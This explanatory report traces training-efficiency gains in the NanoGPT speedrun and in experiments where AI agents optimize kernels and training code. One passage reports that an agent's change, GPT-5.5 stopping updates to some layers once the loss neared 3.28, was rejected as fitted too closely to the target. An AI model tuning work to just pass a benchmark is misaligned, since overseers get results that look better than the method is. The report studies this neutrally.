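Most of the whole-run speedups so far came from systems gains, and each company published only a few figures. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest that has produced more than 80 successive improvements to one complete training task. Entrants may change almost anything about how the model learns, so the series includes algorithmic gains as well as systems gains. The code behind each record is public.

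### The contest and its times

Entrants train a small language model on eight H100 GPUs until its loss on text it hasn't seen reaches 3.28, and the fastest run holds the record. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of e^(−3.28), or about 3.8%. The target comes from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduced GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. The program's 45-minute run in May 2024 became the first record.

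The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024), the contest's code repository, let entrants change the model, optimizer, batch size and kernels, but not the text or its order. Entrants must submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target. The recorded time excludes compilation, which takes about seven minutes.

According to METR, 36 contributors had set 77 records by March 2026 and cut the training time to 1.43 minutes, 31 times as fast as the original program. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reported that the company's AI system had lowered the best time from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. This is the latest published time and is 35 times as fast as the original.

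The gains per record fell sharply after the first eight months and then stayed about the same:

| Period | Records | Training time | Average cut per record |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 1 to 19 | 45 to 3.14 minutes | 13.7% |
| January to October 2025 | 19 to 41 | 3.14 to 2.35 minutes | 1.4% |
| October 2025 to March 2026 | 41 to 78 | 2.35 to 1.43 minutes | 1.3% |

The second row adjusts for new timing rules and a software update, which together raised record 21's time from 2.93 to 3.01 minutes without any change to the method.

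Progress in the speedrun slowed in the first half of 2025 and then picked up again. At the end of May the record was 2.97 minutes, only 1.6% below the re-timed record from January. A commenter on *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* recalled thinking that progress had saturated after a 15-fold improvement. The time then fell by 19% between July and October, and by another 39% by March 2026.

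The plateau may have come from a lack of effort rather than a lack of ideas. One contributor who first appears in the record list in July 2025 set nine of the next sixteen records. The changes from that summer were all small. The same article lists sixteen of them, and the biggest saved an estimated four seconds.

### A library, a new optimizer and a one-second gain

Record 12, in November 2024, cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, mostly by adopting FlexAttention, a library the PyTorch developers had just released. FlexAttention builds a fast attention kernel from a short rule that specifies which tokens may attend to which others, so the kernel can skip computing scores for the other pairs. It replaced the previous record's ordinary causal attention over 1,024 tokens and was used on sequences of about 64,000. The next record saved another 7% by starting training with a short attention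 window and lengthening it along the way.

Muon, which set record 3 in October 2024, is the contest's best-known invention. It cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Muon treats the update for each weight matrix as a matrix rather than a collection of separate numbers. It starts with G, a running average of recent gradients. Any matrix can be written as

G = U S Vᵀ

where U and V contain directions and S contains the singular values, which measure how strongly G acts along each direction. Muon replaces G with approximately U Vᵀ. This sets all the singular values to about 1, so a few strong directions can't dominate the update.

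Computing U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead scales G so that no singular value exceeds 1, calls the result X, and repeats this calculation five times:

A = X Xᵀ

new X = aX + (bA + cA²)X

with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. It needs only matrix products, which GPUs do quickly. In each round, a singular value σ becomes aσ + bσ³ + cσ⁵. A value of 0.1 goes to 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 1 ends at 0.70. The two started a factor of ten apart and end up almost equal, though neither is exactly 1. Jordan and colleagues chose coefficients that raise small values quickly and found that the remaining spread, from about 0.68 to 1.13, made little difference to training.

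By one estimate, a model trained with Muon learns about 1.5 times as much from each token as one trained with Adam, and Muon adds less than 2% to the training time. The added time was larger at first. Record 6 divided Muon's extra work among the GPUs and cut the training time from 15.2 to 13.1 minutes. Record 27 included a kernel that exploits the symmetry of X Xᵀ, record 38 replaced Muon's five-round calculation with a better one, and record 41 introduced a variant called NorMuon. One algorithmic improvement thus made several later ones possible, both to the algorithm and to its implementation. According to METR, the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 also use Muon.

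Record 34, from September 2025, is more typical of the later records. It mixes a little of each token's vector into the vector of the next token, so the model gets some information about the previous token without using attention. This saved 1.1 seconds, or 0.7%. Its contributor told METR that he spent about 25 hours on it, including 20 studying the text and the behaviour of attention heads before he had a promising idea.

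### Where the ideas came from

In April 2026, a METR researcher used an AI coding assistant to classify the records by origin. Imported ideas came directly from a paper or library, adapted ideas significantly changed existing work, and invented ideas originated in the contest. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to imported ideas, 3.0-fold to adapted ones and 1.6-fold to invented ones. These factors multiply to about 32, which differs from the total speedup of 31 only because of rounding.

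METR counts only Muon as an invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the records after that. Much of the early progress therefore came from catching up with published research. The original program reproduced a 2019 model, so contributors could adopt several years of existing research within months, but they could do this only once.

The early gains also required little originality. METR rated the depth of each idea, and those it called shallow or moderate account for a factor of 21 in the total 31-fold speedup. The deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. But a deep idea can be more useful outside the speedrun. Muon cut training time by about a fifth when it was introduced, less than FlexAttention did, but it has since been used to train leading models.

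Classifying an idea as invented or borrowed is a matter of judgement. Muon counts as invented, although its central calculation came from a draft paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, and much of its design came from an earlier speedrun with an image model. The exact factors are therefore less certain than the broad claim that borrowed ideas produced most of the gain.

Contributors also changed what they worked on. Early records came mostly from changes to the model's architecture, later ones from changes to attention and parallelization, and more recent ones from changes to optimizers and kernels. The total in the theoretical example also kept falling because the engineers moved from one part to the next.

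### The labor cost of each 1%

Records show how much the time fell but not how much work it took. In July 2026, METR tried to estimate the cost. It interviewed two prolific contributors and asked them about six of their records:

| Record | Time saved | Hours reported | Hours per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | 0.7% | 25 | 36 |
| 38 | 0.3% | 16 | 53 |
| 43 | 1.3% | 5 | 4 |
| 46 | 2.0% | 40 | 20 |
| 53 | 2.4% | 28 | 12 |
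| 58 | 3.1% | 28 | 9 |
| Total | 9.8% | 142 | 14 |

METR then had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the hours behind every record from the code changes, discussions and logs. The estimates averaged 13 hours per record, or 10 hours per 1%. For the six records in the table, the model's total was well below what the contributors had reported, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gives about 16 hours per 1%, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. On this basis, the whole series up to April 2026 took 1,650 hours of work, worth about $250,000.

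From record 19 to record 82, the training time fell by 57%, and no single record contributed more than 8%. This equals 84 successive cuts of 1%, each measured from the time just before it. METR saw no clear rise in the cost of a 1% cut as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the growth model, a constant cost over one doubling of efficiency means that β, which measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, is close to 0.

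METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and even within this range the data are too rough to rule out moderate diminishing returns. If β were 0.5, the hours needed for a 1% gain would have risen by 41% over the doubling. The judge's estimates vary by more than that from one record to the next (13 hours, plus or minus 8), and the contributors' own figures range from 4 to 53 hours per 1%.

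The judge's evidence also covers the change that worked but hardly any of the failed attempts, where the trend would be most likely to show. Both contributors said that failed ideas took up most of their time. For record 46, the judge estimated around 7 hours, while the contributor reported 40, spent largely on reading and experiments. If contributors now go through more failures for each success, the judge's estimates could easily miss the increase.

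Both contributors said that fewer ideas remained, but that their improved tools and intuition roughly made up for this. The effort required can therefore stay stable while the task gets harder, as long as the people working on it keep getting better, but a newcomer would face the harder task without their experience.

METR's figures leave out a lot of work, too. One contributor estimated that he spent about 500 hours in a year thinking and talking about ideas in general, which would raise the total for the whole contest by 30%. The figures also exclude the work of people who tried and never set a record, and the research behind the papers that contributors drew on. METR found that an invented improvement took about eight times as much work per 1% as an imported one, but only because others had already done most of the work on the imported idea.

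How to treat imported ideas makes a large difference to β. Before record 19, each 1% cost about $200, less than a tenth of the later cost. Suppose we treat the whole series as one curve and compare the midpoints of the two stretches. Efficiency at the later midpoint was 5.8 times as high, and the cost of 1% was 12.5 times as high. That gives

β = log(12.5) / log(5.8) ≈ 1.4

The same data give a β of about 1.4 if the easy early gains are included, and about 0 if they aren't. METR has a good reason to exclude them, since they took little effort only because the original research was done outside the contest. But later records also draw on published research, so excluding the early gains only partly corrects for this.

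One statistical analysis of the series also finds a slowdown after the early records. It plots time against record number on logarithmic scales and places the main break at record 12, where the slope falls from 0.80 to 0.53. Even at a constant slope, gains shrink as records accumulate. At 0.53, halving the time requires the total number of records to grow 3.7-fold. The early slowdown is real, but later gains were larger than the fitted line implies. The line would have predicted a 29% cut in time between records 41 and 78, and the actual cut was 39%.

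### Less arithmetic rather than faster arithmetic

Utilization limits how much of the speedup could have come from systems gains. According to *Modded-NanoGPT*, the original program trained on 10 billion tokens. With 124 million parameters and 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, this takes 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. Eight H100s running at their 16-bit peak would take 15.7 minutes, so a 45-minute run has a model FLOPs utilization (MFU) of about 35%. Full utilization would have made the original computation 2.9 times as fast. To get from 15.7 minutes to 1.43, contributors had to reduce the arithmetic by a factor of at least 11, or slightly less allowing for the faster 8-bit arithmetic that some records use in the output layer.

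They did this mainly by making the model learn from less text. According to the repository, a run of 2 minutes and 20 seconds used 0.73 billion tokens, 14 times fewer than the original program. Training was 19 times as fast by then, so the chips also processed about 1.4 times as many tokens per second. Contributors achieved some of that increase by removing layers and shortening attention windows, which reduced the arithmetic per token.

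According to an estimate of the FLOPs in each record, made with the help of AI models, almost all of the speedup since 2024 came from doing less arithmetic. Systems improvements contributed a factor of only about 1.1. When the contest began, the program already had many of the obvious systems improvements, such as fused kernels and FlashAttention.

A factor of 1.1 seems low compared with individual records. Record 6 split up Muon's work, record 7 upgraded PyTorch, record 10 stored activations in 16 bits, and records 22 to 25 improved communication between GPUs and upgraded PyTorch again. Together, these seven records made training almost 1.4 times as fast. In the article on the summer of 2025, engineering changes account for about 9 of the 28 seconds saved.

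The two figures can both be right if algorithmic changes lowered chip utilization in the meantime. Muon added work that doesn't count towards the model's own arithmetic, though record 6 later spread this work over the GPUs. Several records also reduced the batch size, which tends to lower utilization. The factor of 1.1 would then be the net gain after systems improvements had made up for these losses. New algorithms probably lowered utilization here, as new chips did in the history of FlashAttention before new kernels restored it.

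This also helps explain why the records kept improving after the systems gains leveled off. At the original precision and amount of arithmetic, systems gains on eight H100s could speed up training by at most a factor of 2.9, while the amount of arithmetic has already fallen by a factor of more than 11. There must be a minimum amount of computation needed to train a model of this size to a loss of 3.28, but nobody knows how to calculate it, so the continued progress shows only that contributors haven't reached it yet.

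### Training GPT-2 since 2019

The contest started from code that was already much better than what OpenAI had used for GPT-2 in 2019. METR cites two estimates of the total improvement since then. Parker Whitfill estimates that training has become 707 times as fast on fixed hardware, while Hans Gundlach estimates that its cost has fallen by a factor of about 75.

Whitfill and Gundlach largely agree about algorithms. Both find that the FLOPs needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year, or 27 to 41 over seven years. Dividing each total by this range leaves a factor of 17 to 26 for everything else in Whitfill's estimate, and only about 2 to 3 in Gundlach's.

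Most of the gap may come from the choice of starting point. Whitfill's figure includes the gain from moving to 16-bit arithmetic, a change laboratories can make only once. On an A100, the 16-bit matrix units have 16 times the peak speed of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so this change could account for most of his remaining factor. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on TPUs, whose matrix units already worked in 16 bits, so a comparison with the actual cost in 2019 would not show the same gain.

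Karpathy made a similar comparison for the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. In a January 2026 post quoted by Willison (2026), he puts OpenAI's cost of training it at about $43,000, for 32 TPUs at $8 an hour each over seven days. A model trained with his own program, nanochat, scored slightly higher on a set of 22 benchmarks after 3.04 hours on eight H100s, which cost about $73. That is a 600-fold reduction in cost, or about 2.5-fold a year. Karpathy says many of the latest improvements originated in the speedrun.

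Part of this reduction comes from cheaper computing. A TPU v3 device cost $8 an hour and had a peak speed of 420 trillion FLOPs per second. If OpenAI used 32 of them, they could have done 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs at peak speed during its run. The chips in Karpathy's run could have done 8.7 × 10¹⁹. Karpathy's run therefore needed 94 times less peak computing capacity, and each unit of capacity cost about 6 times less. The factor of 94 is close to Gundlach's 75, though it also includes the effect of better training text, which the speedrun rules out.

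### How far the results carry over

A model that trains in under two minutes is very different from one that trains on thousands of chips for months, but the contest provides some evidence about somewhat larger models. A second track, for a 350-million-parameter model, started at 5.8 hours. In January 2025, Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, cut this to 29.3 minutes in a single step by scaling up the methods from the small track. The larger model then trained 12 times as fast as at the start, compared with 15 times for the small one at that date.

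Jordan and colleagues also scaled up the methods of October 2024 to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Matching GPT-2's score on a test of everyday reasoning cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's program, a factor of 2.5. On the small model, the same methods had given a speedup of about 3.4 to 3.8. The comparison is loose because the targets differ, but in both cases most, but not all, of the gain carried over.

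The losses could be greater at the size of today's leading models. Jordan and colleagues expect some of their methods not to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on the output layer's scores. The contest may also miss the improvements that matter most for large models, because a method that helps only at that size can't set a record. METR points out that the biggest efficiency gains in other experiments came from methods whose benefit grows with scale.

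Tuning to a single target causes further problems. Contributors can adjust learning rates and schedules until the loss just reaches 3.28 at the last step, and those settings may not help another model. Records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, narrowly missed the target, with an average loss of 3.281. The rules had exempted them from statistical testing because they changed only the systems side. Jordan let them stand because the cause was probably an unrelated change he had made.

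Overheads that take a fixed number of seconds also matter more as the run gets shorter. Fetching data in the background saved an estimated 1.5 seconds in September 2025, which was about 1% of the run by then. The same saving would have been less than 0.1% of the original 45-minute run, and it would be negligible in a run that lasts months. The organizers have excluded some overheads from the timing, including kernel warm-up before training starts. The more of the remaining time goes to fixed overheads, the less a new record shows about the cost of training larger models.

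## Experiments in which AI agents do the optimizing

People set almost all of the speedrun's records. METR (2026) found only four records, from late 2025 and early 2026, credited to an AI agent alongside a human contributor, and judged the agents' contributions relatively shallow. For example, one agent fused the kernel that computes the loss, and another changed how a kernel accesses memory.

Several groups have also let agents work on kernels or training programs for days at a time. Unlike a list of records, these experiments show how an agent's gains grow as it works longer. The results range from no gain to a 52-fold speedup, largely because some agents started from code that experts had heavily tuned and others from code that nobody had optimized.

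### Seven days on an attention kernel

Attention on Nvidia's B200 is among the hardest operations to speed up further, since FlashAttention-4 already reached up to 71% of the chip's peak speed. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work on it for seven days without human help. The agent, which Nvidia built around Claude Opus 4.6, could read hardware manuals and existing kernels, including the source code of FlashAttention-4. It chose what to change and tested each attempt on a B200. It saved a new version only if the results were correct and the kernel ran at least as fast as the best one so far. It explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions.

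The kernel's speed rose in jumps. Between them lay plateaus, on which new versions changed details without a measurable gain. The five largest jumps came with versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33. Chen and colleagues give the gains from the last three:

| Version | Change | Gain without causal mask | Gain with causal mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Always apply the softmax correction instead of first checking whether it is needed | 8.1% | 1.6% |
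| 30 | Start correcting one block's output while the next block's matrix product is still running | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| 33 | Give more registers to the threads that do the corrections | 2.1% | About 0 |

Before version 20, the kernel skipped the correction whenever the largest score hadn't changed. This saved arithmetic, but threads had to wait for each other at every check. Version 20 always multiplied, by 1 if there was nothing to correct, which took less time. Version 33 gave the correcting threads more registers. This increased speed partly because version 30 had made those threads one of the limits on the kernel's speed, so one improvement made another worthwhile, as with Muon in the speedrun.

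None of the last seven versions brought a comparable jump, and Chen and colleagues say the curve shows diminishing returns. Some of the plateaus occurred because the search had stalled while the kernel could still be improved. AVO includes a supervisor that watches for stagnation and suggests new directions, and Nvidia credits it with helping the seven-day run get past its plateaus. In 24-hour tests on a different attention kernel, the agent reduced the running time to 18.4 microseconds with the supervisor but only to 34.6 without it.

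Using more computing power also helped, but the returns fell steeply. The best of eight 32-hour runs reached 15.5 microseconds on that kernel, and eight runs that shared their results every four hours reached 14.7. Each group used about eleven times as much GPU time as the single 24-hour run, and produced kernels 1.18 and 1.26 times as fast as that run's, respectively. The comparison is rough because the tests were separate.

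The final kernel from the seven-day run reached 1,668 trillion FLOPs per second, or 74% of the B200's peak. With a causal mask, it was 5.0–10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4–3.5% faster than a recent version of cuDNN. Without the mask, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts and matched it, within noise, on shorter ones. The agent had tuned the kernel on exactly these text lengths and batch sizes. Over a wider set of 80 combinations, it averaged 3.0% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 10.0% faster than cuDNN, which fell furthest behind on large batches of very long texts.

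### What the kernel saves in a training step

Suppose attention takes 20% of a training step. If all of it became 10.5% faster, Amdahl's law gives an end-to-end speedup of

1 / (0.8 + 0.2/1.105) = 1.019

or 1.9%. But the agent tuned only the forward pass. According to the cycle counts for FlashAttention-4, the forward pass accounts for about 28% of attention's minimum training time, or 5.5% of the step in this example. The speedup is then about 0.5%. With the average lead of 3.0% instead of the best case, it falls to less than 0.2%.

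The agent may save more engineering time than training time. Chen and colleagues asked it to adapt the kernel to grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share the same keys and values. This took the agent about 30 minutes, and the new kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. As with AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's kernel, the time saved could help a laboratory that supports many variants of an operation, even if the training step hardly gets faster.

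### Less optimized starting points

The same system achieved much larger speedups on some other kernels:

| Kernel | Reference | Agent's time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | Flash Linear Attention, an open-source library | 7 days | Up to 4.1× |
| 8-bit mixture of experts | A benchmark's reference kernel | 24 hours | 1.60× |
| Sparse attention | Kernel by the AI company MiniMax | 24 hours | 1.49× |
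| 4-bit grouped matrix products | OpenAI's Triton kernel | 24 hours | 1.10× |
| Triangle attention, used to predict protein structures | Nvidia's own library | 7 days | About 1.05× |

GatedDeltaNet is a newer alternative to ordinary attention that needs less computation. Far fewer engineers have worked on it, and its reference library is written in Triton, which had also been much slower than FlashAttention-4 on the B200. The 4.1-fold speedup is the best case, measured on batches of eight texts with 4,096 tokens each. On triangle attention, the agent also had seven days but gained only about 5% over the reference, an Nvidia library. The kernels differ in other ways too, so the quality of the reference can't explain the whole range of speedups.

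In *KERNELSHIFT*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2026) offer a better-controlled comparison. They gave agents simple, unoptimized kernels for an Arm processor and allowed 40 calls to tools that compile, test or inspect the code. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote kernels that were on average 2.6 times as fast as those in ncnn, a general-purpose library, and 1.8 times as fast as those in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models. When compared with kernels that Arm's engineers had tuned by hand, its kernels were only 0.70 times as fast, even though they were about 20 times as fast as the code the agent had started from.

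This matters for interpreting results from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic asks its models to speed up a program that trains a small language model. The speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an August 2026 report by Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, states that the task runs on ordinary processors (CPUs) rather than GPUs.

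The speedup of 52 didn't make a laboratory's training 52 times as efficient. It also can't be multiplied by the earlier speedups, because every model starts from the same program and the 52 already includes whatever the earlier models could do. Suppose the original program ran at 1% of the processor's peak speed. A model that makes it 3 times as fast raises this to 3%, and one that makes it 52 times as fast raises it to 52%. If the program still does the same arithmetic, later models together can add at most another factor of 1.9.

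If one of these models worked on a frontier training program that already runs at 40% of peak, raising it to 52% would speed it up by a factor of only 1.3, because engineers have already made most of the improvements that the test program lacks. Anthropic's series is good evidence that models have become much better at optimizing code on their own, but testing whether they also keep improving frontier code requires starting them from frontier code.

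### Agents at the speedrun frontier

The NanoGPT speedrun is such a starting point, at least for a small model. In *Progress over Points*, Jin, Hendryx and Nath (2025) started from the August 2025 record and had OpenAI's o3 model write about 900 modified programs, using a system similar to AlphaEvolve. The best one cut the training time from 175.2 to 172.7 seconds, or 1.4%, mainly by storing the large weight matrices in 16 bits. Three other models, which had 50 rounds instead of 90, cut it by between 0.2% and 1.1%. Human contributors cut the time by 19% between July and October 2025.

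Picking the fastest of hundreds of programs tends to overstate the gain, because some runs are fast by chance. METR tried to correct for this in an experiment published in July 2026. Six models each started from record 78, at 85.56 seconds, and could spend up to $10,000, including GPU costs, over five days. METR then reran each apparent improvement more than 40 times. In the reruns, Opus 4.8's version trained about 1.5% faster than the starting record, and the version by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1% faster. The apparent improvements from two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, disappeared.

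At METR's estimate of $2,500 of human labor for each 1%, $10,000 would have bought an improvement of about 4%. People are therefore the better investment at that budget. As in the apple-picking model, agents can be better at a small enough budget. METR calls the budget at which the two are equal the agent's expenditure horizon. If g(x) is the agent's gain in percent after it has spent x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon is the x at which

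g(x) = x / c

With c at $2,500, the horizon is $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. METR also calculated it for two other values of c, since the cost of human improvements is so uncertain. Dividing each horizon by c gives the agent's gain at that level of spending, so the figures also trace the returns curve:

| Assumed human cost of 1% | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Gain at that point | Horizon, GPT-5.5 | Gain at that point |
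|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

METR describes the gains of the newer models as roughly logarithmic into the thousands of dollars, meaning that each doubling of spending adds about the same amount. For Opus 4.8, spending doubled almost five times between $120 and $3,300, and each doubling added about 0.25 percentage points. The curve then became flatter than a logarithm. Four times as much spending added only 0.12 points for Opus 4.8 and 0.02 for GPT-5.5. (The $14,400 is more than the agents could spend, so METR presumably extended the curve at its final level.)

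Further progress would be very expensive even if the curve stayed logarithmic. At 0.25 points per doubling, going from a gain of 1.5% to one of 3% would take six doublings, or 64 times as much money. People working at METR's estimated rate would need another $3,750 for the same improvement.

#### How much the setup held the agents back

METR thinks its harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, was inefficient. Each agent had constant access to 32 H100s and ran many experiments, which made up 70–90% of the cost in most runs. The two human contributors METR interviewed mostly worked on one GPU at a time, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records combined.

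Cheaper experiments would let the agents reach the same gains for less money but wouldn't raise the horizon much. A 1.5% gain is worth $3,750 of human labor at METR's rate, so Opus 4.8's horizon could rise from $3,300 to at most $3,750 unless the model also found more improvements.

The starting point may also have held the agents back. Record 78 already included improvements from earlier agents, and in the apple-picking model these would have been the easiest for the next agent to find. Recursive's system later cut the record by 2.8%, so agents can probably achieve more than they did in METR's tests. The agents in those tests also worked alone, and contributors who use agents as assistants may gain more.

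#### Which improvements were worth keeping

The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the two best agents' changes and estimated that about 70% of their ideas would be acceptable. The acceptable ideas account for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or gains of about 0.9% and 0.5%.

GPT-5.5 used its training logs to identify slow data loading and rewrote that part of the program, which saved an estimated 0.4%. The maintainer liked this change best. Opus 4.8 gave more of the training schedule to the final stage, which uses longer contexts, and the model then needed about 60 fewer steps. The maintainer rejected changes that were fitted too closely to the target loss of 3.28. One of these, from GPT-5.5, stopped updating some layers once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target.

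The agents mostly adjusted settings. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants, largely different combinations of a few numbers. The maintainer thought these changes were less useful for other models than typical human contributions, which more often change the architecture or the systems side.

### More models and longer runs

Prime Intellect tested agents on another speedrun track, which counts training steps instead of seconds. Participants may change the optimizer, its schedule and a few related settings, but not the model or the training text. There is no time limit, so an optimizer that needs fewer but slower steps can set a record without saving any training time.

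Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes the first attempt, in which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked for about two weeks. They did around 10,000 training runs, which used 14,000 Nvidia H200 GPU-hours. Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

The agents depended on human ideas for this. Opus 4.7's best results in three successive sessions were 3,100, 3,040 and 2,930 steps. Before the last session, human contributors had overtaken both agents. The agents then built on what people had published in the meantime, and Opus 4.7 made its largest gain since the first session, although the models had not changed. In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. People also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on the work but sometimes to restart or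 redirect an agent.

For its August report, Prime Intellect ran a larger experiment without internet access, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each started from a tuned baseline of 3,290 steps, while the best human result by then was 2,600. A selection of the results shows how progress continued after the first day:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Days | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
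| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 17.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 11.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 10.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 1.1 | 1.7% |

Fable 5 removed 280 steps on the first day and another 284 over the following 7.7 days, or 37 a day. Its progress slowed a lot but hadn't stopped after more than a week.

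These gains are much larger than those in METR's experiment, even for the same model. Opus 4.8 removed 8.3% of the steps here but cut record 78's time by only about 1.5% in METR's. The measures differ, but the starting points probably explain much of the gap. METR's agents started from the best program available in March 2026, whereas people had already shown that the baseline here could be improved by 21%. Fable 5 achieved 82% of that improvement.

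None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect found that nearly all the models came up with the same successful ideas, which resembled published ones, and that the better models ran better experiments. These models measured how much the loss varied by chance, repeated borderline tests and retried ideas that had failed earlier. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it began testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone, and one late retest saved 31 steps.

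The exact ranking is uncertain because two runs by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Prime Intellect usually continued only the most promising of three or more runs, so the final figures show what a model can do on a good attempt.

Intology, the company behind the Locus agent, reports much weaker results in *NanoGPT-Bench*. The agents had about 2.7 days on eight H100s, again without internet access. According to a summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, they recovered only 9.3% of five months of human progress. They spent most of their computing power tuning settings. Some often reasoned about changes to the algorithm but tended to avoid implementing them. The 9.3% and Fable 5's 82% aren't directly comparable, since Fable 5 was the best of 18 models, ran three times as long and had only the optimizer to work on.

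### Transfer to a larger model

Improvements that an agent finds on a very small model are useful to a laboratory only if they also work on larger ones. Karpathy tested this in March 2026 with a system he called autoresearch. An AI agent changed the training code of his nanochat program, trained a small model for a few minutes, and kept the change if the result improved. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together they sped up the training of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%.

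gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) gives more detail. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, and Karpathy applied the changes to one with 24. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. This is a speedup of 1.12 times, or an average of about 0.6% for each of the 20 changes. gu-log describes the changes as additive, but the combined result can't confirm this without a separate measurement of each change on the larger model.

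Testing on the larger model gives some protection against chance results. Among 700 experiments on a small model, some will look good by luck, and luck wouldn't carry over to a model with twice as many layers. But the step from 12 to 24 layers is small compared with the step from 24 layers to a leading model.

Karpathy had already tuned nanochat carefully by hand, but the agent still found clear oversights. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* lists several. A missing multiplier had spread attention too evenly over the tokens, some weights lacked regularization (a penalty that keeps them from growing too large), and one attention window was too short. Other gains came from better initial values and optimizer settings. Correcting an oversight improves efficiency permanently, but a second search of the same kind starts from code without that oversight. The 11% is therefore weak evidence of what the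 next 700 experiments would find.

The agent's 20 changes saved 13 minutes, which is also less than other changes had saved shortly before. Nanochat took 3.04 hours in January, and by March those other changes had cut about an hour from that.

### Whether newer models reopen the search

A plateau may last only until the next AI model is released. In the apple-picking model, this is how one-time gains could add up to steady growth.

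METR's experiment offers some support for this. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 ended their runs with no real progress from record 78, so the newer models effectively continued from the older ones' plateau. Two of the newer models gained 1% and 1.5%. In Prime Intellect's experiment, Fable 5 got further in one day than Opus 4.8 did in three. But newer versions didn't always do better. GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, reached 3,150 steps, while its successor GLM 5.3 achieved no valid improvement.

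The gains at the frontier are still small. A 1.5% speedup corresponds to about 24 hours of human work at METR's rate. For agents to act as a steady multiplier, each new generation would have to find improvements about as large in code that the previous one had already improved. Experiments in which all models start from the same code can't test this. Suppose an older model finds improvements worth 1.5%, and a newer one finds those plus others, for a total of 3%. A laboratory that has already used the older model would gain only about 1.5% from the newer one, even though the newer model's published result is 3%.

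A better test would start each model from its predecessor's final program. Recursive's 2.8% gain comes close to this, because it improved on a record to which agents had already contributed, although people had contributed far more to that record.

Newer models may also do better because they remember more published solutions. METR first started its agents from record 12 (November 2024). Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, then used changes that human contributors had introduced in later records. METR did not count those runs as evidence. None of the models METR questioned knew of any records after number 78, so memory is unlikely to explain the gains in its main experiment. Memory could explain some of the differences in Prime Intellect's experiment, where the models' training data ended at different dates.

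The hardware's peak speed limits how much even a perfect model could improve a kernel. The attention kernel from AVO already runs at 74% of the B200's peak, so later agents can make it at most 1.35 times as fast on that chip unless they change the arithmetic or the precision. Future models have more room to improve the learning algorithm.

A new chip reopens the search for faster kernels, but agents have so far had trouble with unfamiliar hardware. When Huang and colleagues tested agents on Arm's newer matrix instructions, which require a different way of programming, the agents' kernels were far slower than expert ones. On another processor, they gave a smaller model, GPT-5.6-luna, access to successively newer instructions. Its kernels ran at 1.11 times the reference speed with the oldest set, 0.95 times after the first addition and 1.10 times after the second, so the new instructions brought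 no gain. AVO's agent did well on the recent B200, but it could study FlashAttention-4, which experts had already written for that chip.

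## Whether separate efficiency gains multiply

Papers that report a twofold gain in training efficiency usually compare one change with one baseline. Ten such gains multiplied together would be more than a 1,000-fold gain, but a laboratory that adopts all ten changes will almost certainly gain much less.

Efficiency gains multiply when they act on separate factors of training time. Training time is the number of steps times the time per step, so cutting either by a third speeds up training by a factor of 1.5, and cutting both speeds it up by 2.25. When changes save time in separate parts of a run, the combined speedup can exceed the product of the individual speedups. If one change removes 30 of a run's 100 hours and another removes 30 different hours, each alone gives a speedup of 1.43, and the product is 2.04. Together they cut the run to 40 hours, which is a speedup of 2.5.

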